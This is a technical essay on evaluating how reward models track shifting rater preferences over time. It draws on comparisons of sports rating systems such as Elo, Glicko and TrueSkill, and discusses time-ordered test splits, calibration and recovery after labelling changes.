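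Models that need refitting from scratch can be trained on a window of past data. An expanding window keeps all past data, while a rolling window drops the oldest data as new data is added. *Statistical enhanced learning for modeling and prediction tennis matches* (2025) tried both on Grand Slam matches, alongside ordinary cross-validation. *A comparative evaluation of Elo ratings- and machine learning-based methods* started with the 2006 tennis season and added a year at a time to predict each season from 2007 to 2020. With 14 test years, researchers can see whether a method outperforms others regularly or did so in only one season.

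Testing on later comparisons relies on correct dates. Volunteers entered most of Thorrez's data, and if a match is dated too early, a model can use its result to predict matches that were played before it. Preference data have the same problem if the timestamp records when a pair joined the queue instead of when a rater judged it. The order of the two sides can also reveal the winner. In one fighting game, volunteers had listed the winner first in 58% of matches. Many preference datasets always store the chosen response first, so a team should shuffle the order before testing any model whose predictions could depend on it.

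### A random split can pick the wrong model

Machine-learning teams often hold out a random sample of their data for testing. Suppose raters chose the shorter of two answers 70% of the time in the first half of a year, then 40% of the time in the second half and the following month. A model trained on the whole year predicts 55%, while one trained only on the second half predicts 40%.

| Training data | Predicted rate | Log loss on a random sample of the year | Log loss on the next month |
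|---|---|---|---|
| Whole year | 55% | 0.688 | 0.718 |
| Second half only | 40% | 0.734 | 0.673 |

The first model scores better on the random sample, but on the next month it does worse than a coin flip (a log loss of 0.693). It looks perfectly calibrated on the random sample because that sample has the same mix of old and new preferences as the training data.

A random split can also make a model look better at following drift than it is. A model with a separate weight for each month would do well on such a split, because its training data would include labels from every month. In real use, it has to predict labels for a month that isn't in its training data.

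*Skill Issues* randomly split 9,929 Counter-Strike matches from 2017 to 2022 into two halves, and presented the training matches out of order so that its simulated matchmaker had more to choose from. The paper acknowledges that it therefore did not test whether the rating systems could follow changing skill. Its conclusion that the systems differ only marginally may not hold for forecasts of later matches.

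### Twenty games and eleven systems

EsportsBench covers 20 games, including StarCraft, Counter-Strike and Tetris, with results from 1998 onward. It has about 2 million matches for training and 241,000 in the test year, which ended in March 2024. Thorrez used seven-day rating periods throughout.

Each of the 11 systems was tuned for each game with the same two searches. The first tried 1,000 random combinations of settings over wide ranges, and the second tried 1,000 more within 25% of the best values from the first. The table gives averages across games, and accuracy excludes draws.

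| System | What it stores besides ratings | Accuracy | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | Nothing | 65.1% | 0.6083 |
| Multidimensional Elo | A list of numbers for each player's style | 65.1% | 0.6083 |
| Weng–Lin, logistic | A variance per player | 65.1% | 0.6078 |
| Simplified Kalman filter, logistic | A variance per player | 65.2% | 0.6064 |
| Weng–Lin, Gaussian | A variance per player | 65.4% | 0.6062 |
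| Variance-incorporated Elo | A variance per player | 65.5% | 0.6049 |
| Generalized Elo | One fixed variance for everyone | 65.5% | 0.6045 |
| Simplified Kalman filter, Gaussian | A variance per player | 65.7% | 0.6030 |
| TrueSkill | A variance per player | 65.9% | 0.6028 |
| Glicko | A variance per player | 66.0% | 0.6005 |
| Glicko-2 | A variance and a volatility per player | 66.0% | 0.6004 |

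Glicko-2 had a lower log loss than Elo in all 20 games. The gap was widest in Halo (0.572 against 0.588) and almost zero in Tetris. On average, Glicko-2 improved on a coin flip by about 9% more than Elo did. Esports data suit a system that tracks uncertainty, because a few players compete constantly while many others appear only once or twice.

Storing a variance for each player does not explain all of that gain. Generalized Elo gives every player the same fixed variance, yet it achieved nearly half of Glicko-2's improvement over Elo. The logistic Weng–Lin system tracks each player's variance but barely beat Elo. The details of the update seem to matter about as much as tracking each player's uncertainty.

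Individual volatility added almost nothing. Glicko-2 did slightly better than Glicko in six games and slightly worse in two, and the other 12 were tied to four decimal places. Its largest gain was 0.0007, in StarCraft II. This is another reason to prefer one shared drift variance in a reward model.

Multidimensional Elo had the same average log loss as Elo. Tang and colleagues cite work in which extra dimensions improved predictions on synthetic data, and in their own tests they found that flexible systems usually need far more games per player. Thorrez suggests that cycles are hard to find in data as large and noisy as these.

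Glicko's batch updates may also have given it an advantage. The other systems process each week's matches one by one, in an arbitrary order, which may make their ratings less stable. TrueSkill and the Gaussian Kalman filter still achieved about 70% of Glicko-2's improvement over Elo without combining matches, so batching is unlikely to explain most of that improvement. Giving Elo a weekly batch update would test this directly. Thorrez also points out that most earlier comparisons updated ratings after every match, which put Glicko at a disadvantage.

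Thorrez reports no error bars, arguing that the order of the matches rules out the usual resampling. But researchers can run the systems once in the correct order, calculate the difference in log loss for each week, and resample whole weeks. As a rough guide, detecting a gap of g in log loss takes about 16/g independent matches if the better system's probabilities are correct. That is about 2,000 matches for a gap of 0.008, like the one between Elo and Glicko-2, and 160,000 for a gap of 0.0001, like the one between Glicko and Glicko-2.

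### Tennis, football and chess

Duffield and colleagues also ran the earlier tennis test on football and chess, again tuning on three years of matches and testing on the next. The log losses for football and chess also cover draws, so they aren't comparable with those for tennis.

| Sport | Elo, training years | Extended Kalman filter, training years | Elo, test year | Extended Kalman filter, test year |
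|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women's tennis | 0.640 | 0.640 | 0.636 | 0.635 |
| English football | 1.000 | 0.988 | 0.973 | 0.965 |
| Chess | 0.802 | 0.801 | 1.001 | 0.972 |

The systems performed almost equally well in tennis. In chess, they were almost equal on the training years but clearly different on the test year, so a comparison on the training data alone would have missed the difference. Every system's log loss also rose sharply in the chess test year. Duffield and colleagues do not explain why, though a fall in the share of draws could have that effect.

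They conclude that systems with an explicit model of changing skill significantly outperform Elo and Glicko. Their results support a narrower claim. Glicko only matched Elo in tennis, and they did not score it in the other two sports because it doesn't give probabilities for draws. With one test year per sport, they also can't measure how much the gaps vary from year to year.

### Why one score is not enough

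Log loss measures the quality of the probabilities, while accuracy counts only how often the favourite won. Kovalchik also calculated a calibration ratio, the number of wins a method predicted for higher-ranked players divided by the number they actually had. A ratio below 1 means the method predicted too few. These are some of the results for men's tennis in 2014:

| Method | Accuracy | Log loss | Calibration ratio |
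|---|---|---|---|
| Bookmakers' odds | 72% | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| Elo, whole careers | 70% | 0.59 | 1.03 |
| Elo, one year | 67% | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Regression on rankings | 67% | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| Bradley-Terry, two years | 65% | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Bradley-Terry, one year | 62% | 0.67 | 0.80 |

The Bradley-Terry model predicted about 1,300 wins for the higher-ranked players, who had 1,631. A likely reason is that Kovalchik fitted it to individual games within matches. A player who wins 55% of games wins far more than 55% of matches, so the probability of winning a game understates the stronger player's chance of winning the match. The calibration ratio revealed this mismatch, which accuracy alone would not have done.

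A later study of men's tennis, *Gaussian Process Priors for Dynamic Paired Comparison Modelling* (2019), found that log loss and accuracy can favour different systems. Its best model, which represents each player's strength as a smooth curve over time, had the lowest log loss, at 0.631, compared with 0.635 for Glicko and 0.638 for Elo. But Elo picked the most winners, 64.4% compared with 63.7%. For reward models, log loss should usually take priority when the two disagree, because policy training uses the size of a reward gap as well as its direction.

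Calibration can also separate methods with similar accuracy. *A Unified Benchmark of Machine Learning and Deep Neural Networks* (Poudel, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) tested methods on later tennis matches and found 65.9% accuracy for Elo and 66.2% for neural networks. The average gap between forecast and actual win rates was 0.008 for the neural networks and 0.014 for the methods they were compared with. Adding Elo ratings as inputs to simpler models raised accuracy to 67.5%, a larger gain than any change of neural network produced. The paper's training and test sets add up to far more observations than its stated total, so the small differences it reports may be unreliable.

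Comparing scores across studies can reveal a problem that no single study would show. *Weighted Elo rating for tennis match predictions* (Angelini, Candila and De Angelis, 2022) forecast 19,123 men's matches one day ahead, updating the ratings after each day's play. Weighted Elo, which counts the margin of victory, picked 78.2% of winners, and standard Elo picked 77.9%. A paired test of their log losses clearly favoured the weighted version. But for 2014 alone, standard Elo scored 78.7%, compared with 70% in Kovalchik's study, which used the same formula for K. A simple regression on rankings also scored higher, at 76% compared with 67%. Bookmakers scored only 72% in Kovalchik's data, so the higher figures may reflect a difference in the matches or the scoring. A team that sees a similar jump should check for data leakage.

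Bookmakers' odds give tennis researchers a rough idea of how accurate predictions can be. Having more than one rater judge the same pairs can provide a similar estimate for a reward model. If a second rater agrees with the first on 68% of pairs, even a perfect model can match a rater's choice at most 80% of the time, so an accuracy of 90% would be a warning sign.

### The same test for a reward model

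A team can run this test on a year of its own comparisons if it has recorded the topic of each one and the details that the drift checks need. The first 26 weeks are for initial training, the next 13 for choosing settings, and the last 13 for the final score. Each model predicts a week's choices at the start of that week and learns from them only afterwards.

| Model | What it learns from | Setting to tune |
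|---|---|---|
| Static | All comparisons so far, equally weighted | None |
| Recent only | The last few weeks | Length of the window |
| Discounted | All comparisons so far, with less weight on older ones | Discount factor |
| Filtered | All comparisons so far, in date order | Drift variance |

All four models should use the same frozen features, so that they differ only in how they treat time. They should also get the same number of tuning attempts, including for regularisation, as the systems in EsportsBench did. The static model has to receive each new week's data like the others. If the team trained it only once, the adaptive models might win simply because they had seen more comparisons.

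The team should test the reward model's predictions as far ahead as it will rely on the scores. If policy training takes six weeks and the finished policy then serves users for three months, predicting next week's labels is too easy a test. The team can save each week's model and test it on labels from one, six and eighteen weeks later. If raters' tastes tend to return to what they were, a model trained on a short window of recent labels may beat one trained on a longer window at one week but do worse at eighteen.

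The team should score each topic and rater group separately because the average can hide a loss. If one vendor supplies 70% of the labels, a model can improve its average by following that vendor while its forecasts for everyone else get worse. As in the earlier change-of-mix example, the team should keep each group's weight fixed when it averages. New raters need a separate score too. *The Evaluation of Rating Systems in Team-based Battle Royale Games* (Dehpanah, Ghori and colleagues, 2021) found that including new players strongly affected some measures of performance in the game PlayerUnknown's Battlegrounds.

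The team can easily adapt Kovalchik's calibration ratio by dividing the predicted number of times raters choose the longer answer by the actual number. In the earlier example, raters' preference for an answer 200 words longer fell from 69% to 55%, so a model that had missed the change would have a ratio of 1.25. Similar ratios for caution, tone or flattery would show which weight was out of date.

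The rule of 16/g gives a minimum size for the test. A gap of 0.008 between two models takes about 2,000 comparisons to detect, or four weeks at 500 a week. But if medical questions make up one comparison in a hundred, 13 weeks of data include only 65 of them, enough to detect only a very large gap. Choices by the same rater are correlated, so the team should calculate error bars by resampling whole raters, and check them by resampling whole weeks.

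### A control without drift

Adaptive models can beat a static model for reasons other than drift, and they can also do worse than it without anyone noticing. To measure both effects, the team can use one static model to simulate a year of choices without drift, as in the earlier diagnostic procedure. The adaptive models should not beat the static one on these choices by more than chance would explain.

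Discounting old comparisons increases estimation error. For a well-specified reward head without regularisation, the extra log loss from estimating d weights with n comparisons is about d/(2n). With 512 weights and a year of 500 comparisons a week, that is 0.010 for the static model. A weekly discount of 0.95 leaves about as much information as 17,000 equally weighted comparisons, so the extra loss rises to 0.015. Drift therefore has to raise the static model's loss by more than 0.005 before discounting helps. Regularisation would reduce the extra loss for both models.

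The team should also simulate a dataset with a known change in preferences, as the NS-DPO experiments did. If the adaptive models can't beat the static one on this dataset, the test is too small or the code has an error.

### Recovery after a known change

A 13-week average is a poor measure of how a model adapts to sudden change. New labelling instructions provide a natural experiment, because the team knows when they took effect. The team can measure recovery time as the number of weeks until a model's log loss comes within 0.01 of the best achievable under the new instructions.

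Suppose raters chose the more cautious answer 73% of the time for a year, and under the new instructions they choose it 50% of the time. At first, every model's log loss is 0.12 too high. If labels arrive at a steady rate, and we ignore sampling noise, the models recover as follows:

| Treatment of old data | Recovery time |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | 119 weeks |
| Discount of 0.95 per week | 22 weeks |
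| 13-week window | 9 weeks |

A filter that adds a large amount of variance on the day of the change could recover after roughly 50 informative comparisons, but the team would have to supply the date. A window that started on the same date would recover about as quickly. For a fair comparison, the team should run the test twice, once with the date given to every model that can use it and once without. The second run better shows how the models would handle unannounced changes.

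The team doesn't know the best achievable loss, but it can estimate it by fitting a model to comparisons made well after the change and scoring that model on other comparisons from the same period. It has to score the model being tested on the same pairs, because some weeks are harder to predict than others. Tennis Abstract's *The Post-Covid WTA is Drifting Back to Normal* tracked forecasts after the 2020 shutdown using the Brier score, where a coin flip scores 0.25. The first round in Prague scored 0.247, and the whole tournament 0.212. In Lexington, the first round scored 0.170, better than most tournaments before the shutdown. A 32-player first round has only 16 matches, which leaves a standard error of about 0.04, so the scores from Prague don't show that the forecasts had recovered.

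Comparing forecast accuracy after a break with accuracy in ordinary weeks helps to avoid reporting a recovery that didn't happen. Tennis Abstract found no support in data from 2010 to 2019 for its expectation that forecasts would be worse in the first weeks after the winter break. Nearly all players stop at about the same time, which may be why the break does little to change their relative strength.

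### What better forecasts leave open

The main obstacle to running this test on public data is the lack of detailed records. Chatbot Arena's votes are a natural place to start because researchers have already used them to follow individual voters, but the results might not apply to paid raters working from instructions. Another advantage of the team's own labels, which EsportsBench shares, is that new data keep arriving, so the team can always score a model on choices made after the team fixed the settings.

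Even if one model clearly won, the result would apply mainly to the year tested. If tastes barely changed in that year, the static model would win, and the team would learn little about how the others handle larger changes. A single change of instructions gives only one measurement of recovery time.

Even if a reward model predicts next month's labels better, a policy trained on its scores may not be better. The model may predict well because it reproduces the judgments of careless raters, or of raters whose tastes the policy has changed. It can also misjudge the unfamiliar responses that training produces.

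Tennis betting shows that the same forecasts can make or lose money depending on the odds available. Angelini and colleagues used their ratings to place simulated bets on matches from 2012 to 2020. With the settings they highlight, Weighted Elo earned 3.6% on each dollar staked, compared with 1.3% for standard Elo, when every bet was placed with whichever of 11 bookmakers offered the best odds. With average odds, or the odds of a single large bookmaker, bets based on the same Weighted Elo forecasts lost money.

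For a reward model, the corresponding check is to train one policy with each version, starting from the same model and allowing the same KL divergence from it. Raters can then compare the policies' responses without knowing which policy wrote which. The team should include raters with little exposure to either policy, and ask some of them to judge again after they have had time to act on the answers.
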